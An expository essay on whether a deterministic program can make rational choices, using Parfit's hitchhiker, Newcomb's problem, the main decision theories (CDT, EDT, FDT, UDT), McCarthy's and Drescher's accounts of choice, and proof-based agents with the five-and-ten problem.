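# Whether a fixed program can be a rational decision-maker, and how its designer's view bears on its own

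## A program, its principal and the question

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what each choice will lead to. Its usual examples are people, such as a student deciding whether to study, a gambler or a patient. A computer program also turns information into acts, but its instructions determine what it will do with any given information, and someone else chose those instructions. So it can seem that only that person decided anything, and that calling the program's act rational or irrational praises or blames the wrong party. Economists and philosophers have approached this problem in several ways.

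### The hitchhiker program

An engineer writes the code of a machine that will travel on her behalf and may break down in a desert where only one driver ever passes. The driver can read the code, and he uses it to forecast whether the machine will pay him $1,000 once it reaches the city. His forecasts are right 99% of the time, both for code that would pay and for code that would not. He gives the machine a ride if he forecasts payment, and otherwise drives on. Nobody in the city can enforce the payment. A rescue is worth $1,000,000 to the engineer, and a machine lost in the desert is worth nothing. The machine has no aims besides hers, so their interests do not conflict.

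Before the trip she compares two pieces of code. Code that pays gets its ride whenever the driver reads it correctly, and then costs her $1,000:

0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010

Code that refuses gets a ride only when the driver misreads it, and then keeps the money:

0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

Paying code is better by $979,010, and it would still be better if the driver were much less accurate. If his accuracy is *p*, paying code wins as long as *p* × $999,000 is more than (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000, which is true for any *p* above roughly 0.50025, barely better than a coin toss. The likelihood of the breakdown doesn't change which code is better, because it scales both sums in the same proportion (assuming that the two pieces of code cost the same to write and do equally well everywhere else).

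Now suppose the machine has reached the city. The engineer ends up with $999,000 if it pays and $1,000,000 if it walks away. The rescue has already happened, so paying loses her $1,000 and gains her nothing.

This is Parfit's hitchhiker, with a program in the hitchhiker's place. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagined his own car breaking down at midnight in a desert. He promises the only other driver a great reward, payable at his home. But he is "transparent", so a blush or his tone of voice gives away every lie, and "never self-denying", so he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Once home, he would do worse by paying. He knows this and the driver can tell, so he spends the night in the desert. Parfit argued that he could not solve the problem by deciding on the spot to keep the promise, because nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do. In the version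 in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), the traveler is dying, the payment is $1,000 from a cash machine, the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy, and being left behind is equivalent to losing $1,000,000.

Replacing Parfit's traveler with a machine changes the case in two ways, though less than one might think. The traveler has a disposition, suffers for it, and would have to change it himself if he could. With a machine, one party chooses the disposition and another acts on it. Parfit also had to stipulate the blush that gives the traveler away, whereas a driver can read the machine's code.

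### Two questions that are easy to run together

Suppose the engineer's code has one line for the city, which transfers $1,000 on arrival. That line does not compare options, so calling it prudent seems about as apt as calling a vending machine honest. This raises the question of whether the machine is the kind of thing that can be rational at all.

The engineer had an excellent reason to choose code that pays, because the choice was worth $979,010 to her. Is her reason also a reason for the machine to pay, now that it has had its ride and is in the city?

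Answering one of these questions does not answer the other. Parfit's traveler is a person, as capable of rational choice as anyone, and he still faces the whole puzzle about paying. Conversely, someone could deny that code is ever rational and treat "should the machine pay?" as a loose way of asking what the engineer should have written.

A *program* is a fixed set of instructions that turns inputs into an output. Its *policy* is the mapping it produces from possible observations to acts, however it works internally. The one-line code is a piece of a *lookup table*, a program that stores an output for each input and makes no comparisons when it runs. A second program might work through both of the engineer's sums in the city and then pay, which would give it the same policy. The driver only wants to predict the act, so he has no reason to prefer one program to the other. Someone who asks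 whether the machine is rational may well care which one is running.

The *principal* is the person or process that chooses which program will act on its behalf. Here it is the engineer, though an automatic search through candidate programs could fill the role. The *outside view* is the principal's evaluation of whole programs before one runs, using the information available then. On this view, a program that pays is worth $989,010 and one that doesn't is worth $10,000. The *agent's perspective* is the evaluation of the acts open now, from within the situation, using the information the running program has. In the city, paying is worth $999,000 from this perspective and not paying is worth $1,000,000.

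### Expected utility and Newcomb's problem

Both evaluations use *expected utility*, the average of the values of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Dollars stand in for value throughout. The weights are easy to get wrong. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a student who reasons that she will either pass her exam or fail it, that either way she would have more fun without studying, and that she therefore should not study. Her mistake is to treat passing as equally likely whether or not she studies. Suppose she has a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she does not. Schwarz sets passing without fun at 1, failing without fun at −8, passing with fun at 5 and failing with fun at −2. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.1, and not studying has one of −0.6.

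So each weight has to be the probability of an outcome *if* the agent performs the act, and that "if" has more than one reading. The readings give different weights in Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. Earlier, a *predictor* (someone who forecasts an agent's act, for instance by reading or running its code, and acts on the forecast) put the million in the opaque box only if they forecast that the agent would take that box alone. The predictor is right 99% of the time, and the agent knows all of this.

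| | Forecast: opaque box only | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) is the view that a rational act is one that it would be the best news to learn you had performed. Taking only the opaque box is strong evidence that it contains $1,000,000, so the expected value of doing so is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. The expected value of taking both boxes is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. EDT therefore recommends taking only the opaque box.

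*Causal decision theory* (CDT) is the view that a rational act is one whose expected effects are best. The choice has no effect on a box that the predictor has already filled or left empty, so whatever probability the agent gives to the million being there, taking both boxes comes out exactly $1,000 ahead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the contrast as one between efficacy, which is bringing about something good, and auspiciousness, which is getting a sign of it. Schwarz adds a friend who can see inside the opaque box and will signal which choice would pay better. She would signal "both" whatever she saw, so the agent may as well take both boxes without her signal. The argument on the other side is that people who leave the $1,000 nearly always go home with a million. Schwarz reports over fifty years of debate with no consensus in sight, and *A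 causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) still singles out EDT and CDT as the two most influential schools.

Yudkowsky and Soares proposed a third theory, *functional decision theory* (FDT), on which one should choose as if setting the output of the mathematical function one computes, wherever it is computed. They compare this to two pocket calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither influences the other, but if both work, both show 7336. A predictor with an accurate model of the agent is like the second calculator. An agent who supposes that her own function returns "leave the $1,000" should therefore suppose that the model returned it too. Her expected payoff is then $990,000 if she leaves the $1,000 and $11,000 if she takes it, the same as under EDT. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026), which sides with CDT, describes FDT's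 idea as the same function may be in use "elsewhere and elsewhen".

FDT and EDT disagree when a correlation does not come from a shared computation. Suppose that a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. On the standard form of EDT, one should not smoke, because smoking is evidence of having the lesion. CDT permits smoking, and so does FDT, because the lesion, unlike a predictor, does not work out what anyone will decide.

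*Updateless decision theory* (UDT) is the view that one should follow the policy that is best by one's prior probabilities, even after learning more. CDT and EDT instead recommend the act that is best by the agent's current beliefs, as *Updateless Decision Theory* explains on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this work first appeared. In Newcomb's problem, the agent learns nothing about the opaque box before choosing and so has no new information to set aside. UDT therefore also recommends leaving the $1,000. FDT is closely related to UDT. Yudkowsky and Soares present a version of FDT that compares acts, but they prefer one that compares whole policies.

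In the city, the four theories divide differently. A machine that follows CDT keeps the money, because it already has its ride and paying would gain it nothing. A machine that follows EDT also keeps the money, even though EDT leaves the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem. Its evidence already includes the ride, so paying would indicate only a loss. FDT recommends paying, because the driver used the code to work out what this same function would output in this situation. A machine that follows UDT goes back to the engineer's probabilities, which again give an expected value of $989,010 for paying and $10,000 for keeping the money, so it pays.

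None of the four disputes the engineer's choice of code, and the theories disagree only about the machine. An engineer who follows CDT writes code that pays, because her code will influence the driver's forecast. One who follows EDT does the same, because having written such code is evidence that the driver will give the ride.

### Where the question came from

Game theorists have long worked with something close to a program. In game theory, a strategy is a full plan for what to do in every situation that could arise, which is also what someone must give a computer to make it play chess. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* similarly defines a pure strategy as a choice for every time the player must choose. A strategy is in effect a policy, and once a player has settled on one, a machine could carry it out.

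The economist Ken Binmore proposed modeling rational players as computing machines. In the first part of *Modeling Rational Players* (1987), he complained that the foundations of game theory were in disarray, above all for games in which one player's move gives information to another. He could name at least ten rival notions of equilibrium (roughly, a stable combination of strategies), each with a serious claim to be the right one. In the second part (1988), he explored what it takes to model players as machines. He also imagined players who carry a description of themselves on their foreheads for opponents to read, which is roughly the position of the machine in the desert.

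Binmore modelled players' thinking as the working of machines partly because he thought the usual Bayesian models left no room for conscious choice. The economist Eddie Dekel, discussing a later paper of Binmore's, reports the complaint that these models describe each possible state of the world so completely that the description already includes what every player does. The remedy is odd, because a full description of a machine and its input also includes what the machine does. But a machine model adds a process, a series of steps from the input to the act, and Binmore wanted the theory to cover that process. Dekel was not persuaded that making room for choice requires machines, since a model can leave a player's choice open by giving her a state space that covers everything except that choice. He also thought that models of automata rest on intuition as much as psychological assumptions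 do, and that one can read them more conventionally, as describing players who happen to prefer simple strategies.

Later work in game theory made the principal explicit. In *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games*, Halpern and Pass (2014) have each player choose a Turing machine, the standard idealized model of a computer, to play for her. Her payoff depends on what all the machines do and on how complex they are, so more computation can lower it. The machines' outputs are the moves of the game, and the player does nothing more after choosing her machine.

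Meanwhile other writers, many of them concerned with artificial intelligence, were asking what sort of agent to build. Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treat decision theories as procedures that someone could program into a machine, and they rank them by the average utility obtained by agents that follow them. An engineer choosing code would use the same measure. *Understanding Functional Decision Theory as Program Search* (2026) goes further and recasts FDT as a search through all possible policy programs for the one that ends with the highest utility, which is close to what the engineer does. Yudkowsky and Soares pose a narrower question. Their agent asks what would happen if this very function gave a different output, not what would happen if she ran a different function. Writers disagree about whether the measure for choosing code is also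 the right one for judging the act in the city. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* suggests treating FDT as an account of what to commit oneself to in advance and keeping the word "rational" for the older theories.

Wei Dai had posed the puzzle from the machine's side in 2009, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the post that first set out UDT. Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, with access to its own source code, S, and a string, X, that holds all its memories and sensory data. How should it choose an output, Y? Dai rejects the answer "Run S" because the machine will run S whatever it ends up doing. That advice cannot favor one output over another, even though S and X together already determine Y.

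## Whether a fixed program has options

If Dai's source code and input string already determine the output, it is tempting to conclude that the machine had nothing to choose. Spelled out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Only choices can be rational or irrational.
2. A choice requires at least two acts that the agent can perform.
3. Given its code and its input, a program can give only one output.
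4. So a program's output is neither rational nor irrational.

The machine in the city runs code that pays. Given that code and its input, its only possible output is a transfer of $1,000. If the argument works, calling the payment foolish makes no more sense than calling a landslide foolish.

If people are deterministic, the claim about a single output applies to them too. The laws of nature and the present state of a woman's brain and surroundings would fix what she does next, so she would also have just one "output", and the argument would rule out rational choice altogether. In *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Free Will*, Blum and Blum (2022) accept that a deterministic entity in a deterministic world lacks free will as people usually understand it, though they think it can rightly believe it has free will. If we exempted people on the grounds that they, unlike machines,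 aren't deterministic, we would have to settle a question in physics before we could tell Schwarz's student that skipping her studies was a mistake.

The claim that only choices can be rational is too broad, because beliefs can be irrational and people don't choose them. Schwarz (2020) remarks in *Objects of Choice* that he can't make himself believe at will that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Someone who did believe it with an atlas open in front of her would still be irrational. A defender of the argument can instead say that an *act* is rational or irrational only if the agent chose it. That is more plausible, since accidentally falling down the stairs is neither rational nor irrational, but it assumes that unchosen behavior can't be rational, which is open to dispute.

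There is an apparent counterexample to the claim that a choice needs two performable acts. Suppose you reach a fork in the road while a demon monitors your brain, ready to strike you down if he detects that you are about to decide to turn left. You see good reasons to turn right, and you do, so the demon doesn't intervene. You seem to have made a perfectly good choice, even though you could only have decided to turn right. Schwarz discusses this case but is more worried about a traveler with good reasons to turn *left*. She can't decide to turn left, but if we omitted that option from the description of her problem, we would wrongly predict that she turns right. He is inclined to set such cases aside and restrict decision theory to agents who have full control over their decisions. With that restriction, the premise holds, and the argument depends on what "can" means.

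### Falling from a helicopter, reaching a junction

Decision theory needs some account of "can" in any case. Schwarz imagines a hiker who must turn left or right, and a careless theorist who adds a third option, lifting off into the sky. Lifting off might well have the highest expected utility, and the hiker would then count as irrational under the theory for staying on the ground.

The word "can" has many senses. A pianist can play the piano even when there is no piano in the room. A man with a prior engagement can't accept an invitation. In another sense, if determinism is true, nobody can do anything except what they actually do. Schwarz thinks that none of these senses matters to decision theory, which is concerned with what you control. At a junction on a hike, you control whether you turn left or right, because the turn depends on your beliefs and desires and on how you put them together.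 You have no such control if you fall out of a helicopter, since you will hit the ground whatever you think or want.

To make this precise, he first proposes that an agent can do whatever some variation in her psychological state would bring about. This is too broad, because some variation in your state of mind would make you believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, yet you can't believe that at will. So he adds decisions as a step between attitudes and acts. A decision is *available* if some possible variation in the agent's beliefs and desires would lead to it, and she can perform an act if some available decision would bring it about.

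Determinism is compatible with having options in this sense. The definition requires that different beliefs or desires would have led the agent to act differently, not that she could have acted differently with everything else the same. Schwarz points out that researchers in artificial intelligence routinely use decision theory while assuming that an agent's internal architecture and inputs make its acts predictable. The premise about a single output holds code and input constant. If a program has anything like beliefs and desires, the premise therefore holds those constant too, and they are what its output would have to depend on for the program to be in control.

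Schwarz's account also suggests that a machine's options are the commands it can issue. He describes a robot that assigns probability 0.2 to there being a slippery floor or a glass wall that would stop it moving left. Moving left is not strictly one of its options, because the robot isn't sure it would succeed. It can select a motor command, for which it has an internal label, and it learns from experience what tends to follow, in this case a move to the left with probability 0.8. Similarly, the machine in the city has the option of issuing a transfer instruction, which normally delivers $1,000 to the driver but occasionally fails. It can select the instruction without a description of its own circuits, just as people raise their arms without knowing which neurons are involved.

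It remains unclear which variations count as "possible", and this matters more for programs than for people. Schwarz leaves open whether wanting to touch the spider on the wall is a possible variation of your desires if you are terrified of spiders. An engineer might keep a machine's goals in a separate file or write them into the code. If any rewriting of the code counts as a variation, then even a toaster can play chess, because it would do so if its code were rewritten enough. A sensible limit is to vary only the parts that represent the world and the goals, wherever the engineer put them, and to leave the procedure that combines them unchanged.

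### Cutting the wires

John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, wanted robots that could represent to themselves "I can, but I won't". In *Free Will—Even for Robots*, McCarthy (2000) defines "can" for machines that are as deterministic as possible. He treats the world as a system of simple automata that send each other signals. His test is to cut an automaton's output wires and feed in signals by hand. The automaton can bring about a result if some sequence of signals on those wires would produce it.

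His example has three automata, all of which start in state 0. At each step, the second adds to its own number whatever the first sends, plus twice whatever the third sends. The first sends a 2 at the start and 1s after that, so the second jumps from 0 to 2. Its number never falls, so it is never in state 1. But if the first had sent a 1 at the start, the second would have gone to state 1. So the first automaton can put the second in state 1, but never does. The third automaton can't put it there, because the second receives the 2 from the first whatever the third sends.

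What a person can do depends on where one draws the boundary between him and the rest of the world. If the boundary is at his joints, he can jump over a building, because some sequence of joint movements would carry him over. If it is further in, where nerve signals reach the muscles, he can no longer do that, but he can ride a unicycle even if he never learned how. McCarthy imagines a still deeper boundary, at an "organ of will" that passes decisions on to the rest of the brain. Then the man can't dial the President's private number, because he doesn't know it. One might go on narrowing until a person can do only what he actually does. McCarthy calls that last notion superfluous, and it is the one that the determinism argument uses. It doesn't help anyone decide what to do, because it allows only one act, and the person learns which one only after deciding.

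McCarthy's sense of "can" is generous because it depends only on an automaton's place in the system, not on what is inside it. If we cut the line between the machine and the bank and supply the signal ourselves, one signal sends $1,000 and another sends nothing. So the machine can keep the money, whatever code it runs. In this reasonable sense of "can", a program can give more than one output. But that doesn't show that the program chooses anything, and McCarthy didn't think it did. He ascribed a little free will to a chess program, because it considers alternative moves, and none to a car.

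### Machines that compare and machines that react

A later paper by McCarthy, *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (2002), includes the comparison in the definition. The machine first works out which actions are possible and what each would lead to, then performs the one whose result it prefers. With two actions, it does *a*₁ if it prefers the result of *a*₁ to the result of *a*₂, and otherwise does *a*₂. McCarthy's "greedy John" prefers more wealth to less. One action would leave him with $2 million and the other with $1 million, so it follows logically that he performs the first. The theory of what each action would lead to allows both actions, and adding the rule for choosing rules out one of them. A deterministic process thus uses a nondeterministic theory as a tool, and McCarthy thought the feeling of freedom comes from this.

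By this standard most behavior isn't free. A frog that flicks its tongue at a fly is probably just reacting. Blinking protects the eyes, but people do it without weighing alternatives. Someone who considers whether to risk her eyes by pushing through thorny bushes, however, is exercising free will in McCarthy's sense. People often practice a skill so that they can stop comparing options, because comparing is slow.

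The standard also depends on how a machine chooses its actions internally. The usual program for tic-tac-toe considers moves and their consequences. Because the game has so few positions, a programmer could instead store the right move for each one, and the resulting lookup table would play identically. McCarthy credits only the program that considers moves with free will. He also denies free will to Ken Thompson's programs for chess endings with five or fewer pieces, because they look up their moves. A table for the full game was infeasible, so he conjectured that any successful chess program must compare moves.

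When a task has many possible cases, an agent's behavior can be evidence about its internal structure. McCarthy proposed a test for apes in which a lever knocks a prize off a shelf to the left or right, and six baffles then deflect it toward the ape or toward a rival. The baffles have 64 possible settings. An ape that trained on 32 of them might have memorized what to do. If it then handled the other 32 without further trial and error, McCarthy thought it would be reasonable to conclude that it was predicting the bounces.

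Gary Drescher, another researcher in artificial intelligence, drew a similar distinction between *choice machines* and *situation-action machines*. The philosopher Daniel Dennett explains it in Reason's interview *Pulling Our Own Strings*. A situation-action machine has a set of rules of the form "in situation X, do A", like a list kept in a wallet and consulted for important decisions. A choice machine works out what would happen if it took different actions, and acts on how it values those outcomes. Dennett regards both as machines but considers the choice machine much freer.

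In his talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* (2009), Drescher describes a simulated world in which an agent has fruit on one side and a cliff on the other. The program fixes everything that will happen there. The agent still does better by working out what would happen if it moved each way, and its reasoning about the cliff is part of why it never goes over. Drescher treats choice as a kind of computation. Objecting that no choice took place because the outcome was already determined is like objecting that nobody added a column of numbers because the total was already determined. In his book *Good and Real*, quoted in Tom Clark's review, he says more bluntly that a motor really does exert force, even if physics determined in advance that it would.

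The comparison with addition answers someone who thinks determinism makes choosing an illusion, but it won't persuade someone who accepts that the computation happens and denies that it should be called a "choice". Still, the computation seems to be what matters for judging rationality. If it goes wrong, for example because the agent misjudges what lies beyond the cliff edge, we can criticize and correct it. An agent designed to skip the computation would also get less fruit.

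### Three programs that pay

Suppose the engineer has three programs, all of which pay the driver $1,000. The first calculates her two sums and acts on the larger. The second contains only the rule "pay". The third is a lookup table with an entry for every combination of fee, driver's accuracy and value of a rescue. She filled in the table beforehand by running the first program on each combination.

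| Test | Compares, then pays | Single rule "pay" | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would some other output signal have kept the money? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Would different beliefs or desires have led to a different decision? | Yes | No | Depends on whether its inputs count as beliefs and desires |
| Does it compare alternatives when it runs? | Yes | No | No |

By McCarthy's wire-cutting test, all three programs have the option of keeping the money. On Schwarz's account, the comparing program has that option too. If it believed the driver was 50% accurate, it would value paying code at $499,500 and refusing code at $500,000, and it would refuse. The single-rule program's payment doesn't depend on a belief or desire in this way. That program would refuse only if its rule were replaced, so its payment is more like the fall than the turn at the junction.

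The lookup table is harder to classify. If the accuracy in its input is changed to 50%, it refuses too, exactly when the comparing program would. Schwarz says that what goes through an agent's mind, if anything does, doesn't matter to decision theory, which suggests that the table's inputs could count as beliefs and desires. But he also describes control as sensitivity to how an agent combines beliefs and desires, and it was the engineer who combined them, when she filled in the table. McCarthy's later account and Drescher's distinction more firmly imply that neither the table nor the single rule chooses, because both react to a situation without comparing anything.

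The comparing program fits Drescher's description better than McCarthy's. McCarthy's rule compares the situations that would result from acting now. In the city, paying leads to a situation worth $999,000 and keeping the money to one worth $1,000,000, so a greedy John written as a program would keep the money. The program that pays instead compares how the trip would go, on average, with each kind of code. It still draws up alternatives, scores them and acts on the higher score, which was McCarthy's reason for crediting chess programs, but the scores don't measure the effects of paying. Drescher deliberately allows for this, because he thinks an agent can sensibly act for the sake of things her act doesn't cause. In a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, he thinks she should leave the $1,000 even though she can see the million. Someone who thinks that is the wrong choice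 can still call the process a choice.

So the determinism argument fails for the comparing program, because "can" changes meaning between premises. A choice requires two acts that the agent can perform in the junction sense, but a fixed program is limited to one output only in the sense that holds everything constant. The single rule may well not make choices. If so, the reason is that nothing in it weighs paying against not paying. Determinism can't be the reason, since all three programs are equally deterministic.

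### Deciding what one already expects to do

Another reason McCarthy gave for letting a reasoning program treat several acts as possible is that it hasn't yet computed which one it will perform. A program that can read its own code might be able to compute that, which raises the question of whether it can still decide whether to pay if it already knows that it will.

Philosophers have argued over the human version of this question since the 1970s. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi held that while you are deciding whether to do something, you have no use for a probability that you will do it, and perhaps can't have one. Levi's phrase for this was "deliberation crowds out prediction." Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, sets out and criticizes two of their arguments.

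One argument starts from the definition of a probability as the rate at which someone would bet. Suppose having tea instead of coffee is worth $1 to Ann, and a friend offers her a ticket that pays $5 if she orders coffee. She should buy it at any price below $4, because she can then order coffee and come out ahead. If the ticket pays $50, she should buy it at any price below $49. Her betting rate for ordering coffee is 0.8 with the first ticket and 0.98 with the second, though before the offer she was almost certain to order tea. The rates depend on her preferences and the size of the prize, not on how likely she thought she was to order coffee.

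The other argument is that unconditional probabilities for one's own options would be useless in deliberation anyway. When Schwarz's student compares studying with not studying, she uses the probability of passing *if* she studies and the probability of passing *if* she doesn't, but not the probability that she will study. Levi and Spohn both hold this view, and Levi stresses in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* that it is the main point. Neither thinks it contradictory to have betting rates for one's own options, unless one adds further assumptions.

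The betting argument depends on the assumption that a probability is a betting rate. If a bet is only one way to measure confidence, then Ann's ticket measures hers badly, like a thermometer that heats the water. She was confident that she would order tea until the offer changed her situation. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, rebuts this argument and many others, and suggests a range of uses that probabilities for one's own options could have. According to Katia Vavova's summary, he also argues that the thesis conflicts with mainstream commitments in epistemology and decision theory.

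James Joyce, another critic of the thesis, argues in *Are Newcomb Problems Really Decisions?* (2007) that a deliberator's beliefs about her own acts are closely tied to the immediate causes of those acts. The tie is so close, he thinks, that she can create evidence that outweighs any earlier correlation. Even if statistics suggest that people like her take both boxes, she can override that evidence by making up her mind. Liu and Price argue that Joyce and Levi disagree mostly about words, since both accept that a deliberator doesn't relate to her own pending act as a spectator would.

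Even if Levi is right that these probabilities have no use, having one would remove an option only if certainty about an act ruled out deciding on it. Hieronymi (2026) argues in *Prediction and Decision* that it doesn't, because whether you *will* lose a match and whether *to* lose it are different questions. Evidence about your opponent's strength bears on the first, and the advantages of losing bear on the second. No amount of evidence that you will lose amounts to a decision to lose, but you can have both at once.

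Hieronymi distinguishes being certain of an outcome from being unable to change it by any decision. If a genetic condition gives you a 30% chance of a terminal illness that nothing you do will affect, the outcome is uncertain, but deciding about it is still pointless. Now suppose your best friend is sure that you will adopt a child, and you trust her judgment completely. You are then certain that you will adopt, but you haven't yet come to see the reasons as she expects you to, and the adoption still depends on your deciding. Hieronymi chose an example in which your certainty comes from your friend's testimony to block the reply that it must come from a decision you have secretly already made.

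### A program that reads its own code

The driver is this sort of friend to the machine in the city. Suppose the machine doesn't know whether its code pays, and starts out thinking the two possibilities equally likely. The driver is right 99% of the time, so once the machine has had its ride, it should be 99% confident that it will pay. If it runs the comparing program, that confidence doesn't make the comparison any less necessary. The driver's forecast was accurate because he worked out how the comparison would go, and the machine wouldn't pay without making it.

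Things are different if the engineer takes the single rule "pay" and adds a routine that reads the code and weighs the pros and cons but has no connection to the output. The routine can be certain of the payment, but nothing it concludes can affect it. In Hieronymi's terms, it should treat the payment as a fixed fact to plan around. This machine and the earlier one may be equally sure that they will pay, but only the earlier one has anything to decide.

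Joyce's point about creating evidence applies to statistics about similar programs, which a program can override because its own decision is better evidence than they are. But the program can't override a complete and correct derivation of its output from its code and input, because its decision will agree with the derivation.

Some programs cannot correctly derive their own output before they act. For example, a program that predicts whether it will pay and then does the opposite always predicts wrongly. An outsider could still predict its output correctly, as long as she kept the prediction from the program. Askell (2019), in *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, proposes that similar limits apply even to someone with full information about an agent who does nothing at random. Drescher notes a related difficulty in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor would face an infinite regress if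 the simulation had to simulate itself. The opaque box helps to prevent this by hiding the result from the agent.

A program with access to its code might also change it. Batali (1985), in *A Proposal for Research With the Goal of Formulating A Computational Theory of Rational Action*, planned an agent that would have full access to its own program and control its actions by manipulating that program. He treated thinking as a kind of action, which the same theory of rationality should govern. If the machine in the city had a routine that read the line "pay", compared outcomes and rewrote the line if refusing scored higher, the line would no longer be impervious to the machine's reasoning. The line and the routine together would still be one fixed program with one output for each input, but unlike the line alone, this program could keep the money in the sense that matters at a junction.

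## How a program can compare outputs it will not give

The comparing program pays the driver because it works out what would follow from paying and from keeping the money. Its code allows only one of those outputs, so one of the two outcomes it compares can't happen. In 2010 two LessWrong contributors, Vladimir Slepnev and Vladimir Nesov, showed how a program could make such a comparison by logic alone.

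### A world with nothing left to vary

Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, describes two programs. The first, agent(), returns a number that stands for an act. The second, world(), runs agent() somewhere inside itself and returns the resulting utility. Neither takes any input, and agent() can read the source code of both. With a predictor who is never wrong, Newcomb's problem looks like this:

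```
def world():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if agent() == 2 else 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

Returning 1 means taking only the opaque box, and returning 2 means taking both. The first call to agent() is the predictor's forecast, and the second is the agent's choice. The two calls always return the same value because they run the same code.

In *Controlling Constant Programs*, Nesov (2010) points out that this problem, unlike most optimization problems, has no quantity to adjust, such as a ticket price. If we paste the code of agent() into world() in place of the two calls, we get a single program with no input, which returns the same number every time. We could treat the calls as the adjustable part, replacing both with 1, then both with 2, and comparing the results. That works here, but it fails if the predictor uses her own program, agent2(), which gives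 the same output as agent() but has different code. Replacing only the calls to agent() would leave her forecast fixed, and taking both boxes would look $1,000 better, as it does under CDT. Nesov concludes that the agent has to work out for itself how world() depends on its act.

Slepnev's agent() does this by searching for proofs:

1. It goes through all formal proofs up to some maximum length.
2. It collects every theorem of the form "if agent() returns *a*, then world() returns *u*".
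3. It finds the theorem with the largest *u* and returns the *a* in that theorem.

In Newcomb's problem, two such theorems follow from the code of world() alone. If agent() returns 1, world() returns 1,000,000, and if agent() returns 2, world() returns 1,000. So the program returns 1 and gets the million. If the predictor runs agent2() instead, the search also needs a proof that agent2() returns the same value as agent().

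The desert problem can take the same form if the driver is never wrong. world() would call agent() once for the driver's forecast and once for the act in the city. A proof-searching machine would then prove that paying leads to $999,000 and keeping the money leads to $0, so it would pay.

### Why the false "ifs" do no harm

In formal logic, an "if … then" statement is true whenever its first half is false. Since the program returns 1, the statements "if it returns 2, it gets $1,000" and "if it returns 2, it gets a billion dollars" are both true in this sense. If the program proved the second statement, it would take both boxes.

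One of Slepnev's readers explained why it can't prove the statement. Suppose the program could prove two different results for taking both boxes, say $1,000 and a billion dollars. Since world() returns only one number, the program could then prove that it doesn't take both boxes. It could use that to prove that taking both boxes leads to any sum, including one larger than any it had found for the other act. It would then take both boxes, even though it had proved that it doesn't. This can't happen if its axioms are *sound* (they prove only truths) and the length limit leaves room for the extra steps.

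The program can't run this argument itself and conclude in advance that it will leave the $1,000, because the argument assumes that the program's axioms are consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system containing basic arithmetic can prove its own consistency. An outsider who assumes the axioms are consistent can derive the program's output, but both acts stay open from the program's own point of view. This is a third sense of "can", besides McCarthy's cut wires and Schwarz's variations in belief and desire, and it depends on how much the program is able to prove.

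### Five dollars or ten

Slepnev later called the length limit a magic constant, because nobody can determine the right value from the code of world(). If the limit is too low, the program misses the theorems it needs. If there is no limit, the program needs another rule for when to stop, and some natural rules lead to a strange failure.

The standard example is the *five-and-ten problem*, in which a program can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and its only goal is to get more money. Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the danger. In the version in Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019), the program searches for a proof that taking the $5 leads to more money than taking the $10. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. The program can end up taking the $5, although one would expect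 it to find no such proof. The argument for this uses the following claim, P: if the program takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0.

1. Suppose that a proof of P exists.
2. If the program searches for long enough, it finds the proof and takes the $5.
3. It then gets $5, so the first half of P is true. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half is true as well, because its "if" is false.
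4. So if P is provable, P is true.

The program's axioms are enough to prove all of this. By Löb's theorem (1955), a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. So the program finds a proof of P and takes the $5.

The argument contains no false statements. P is true because the program doesn't take the $10. Searching longer doesn't help, since it only makes the program more certain to find the proof. In Hieronymi's adoption example, being sure of what you will do didn't affect your reasons for doing it. Here, self-knowledge undermines the program's reasons, because the program can represent what would happen if it took the $10 only as a conditional, and that conditional becomes trivially true once the program can prove that it won't take the $10.

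Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, derives the same failure for a program that keeps the first result it proves for each act. Suppose it is provable that the program takes the $5. Then it is also provable that the program doesn't take the $10, and hence that taking the $10 leads to $0. If the program can also prove that its search would reach this proof before the proof that taking the $10 leads to $10, it can prove that it would value the $10 at $0 and take the $5. It follows by Löb's theorem that the program does take the $5. The derivation needs the program to be able to prove this about its search order, because the existence of a proof doesn't settle which proof the program finds first.

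Conditional probabilities have a related problem. The probability of a result given an act is the probability of both divided by the probability of the act. If the program is certain it won't take the $10, this means dividing by zero.

### Keeping the program in the dark

Looking at short proofs first would repair the five-and-ten problem, because the proof that the $10 bill yields $10 is very short and the program would find it in time. But Demski and Garrabrant note that spurious proofs can be short too, and that they don't get much longer as the world gets more complicated. If we rewrite world() to do the same thing in a more roundabout way, the shortest proof may well be the spurious one.

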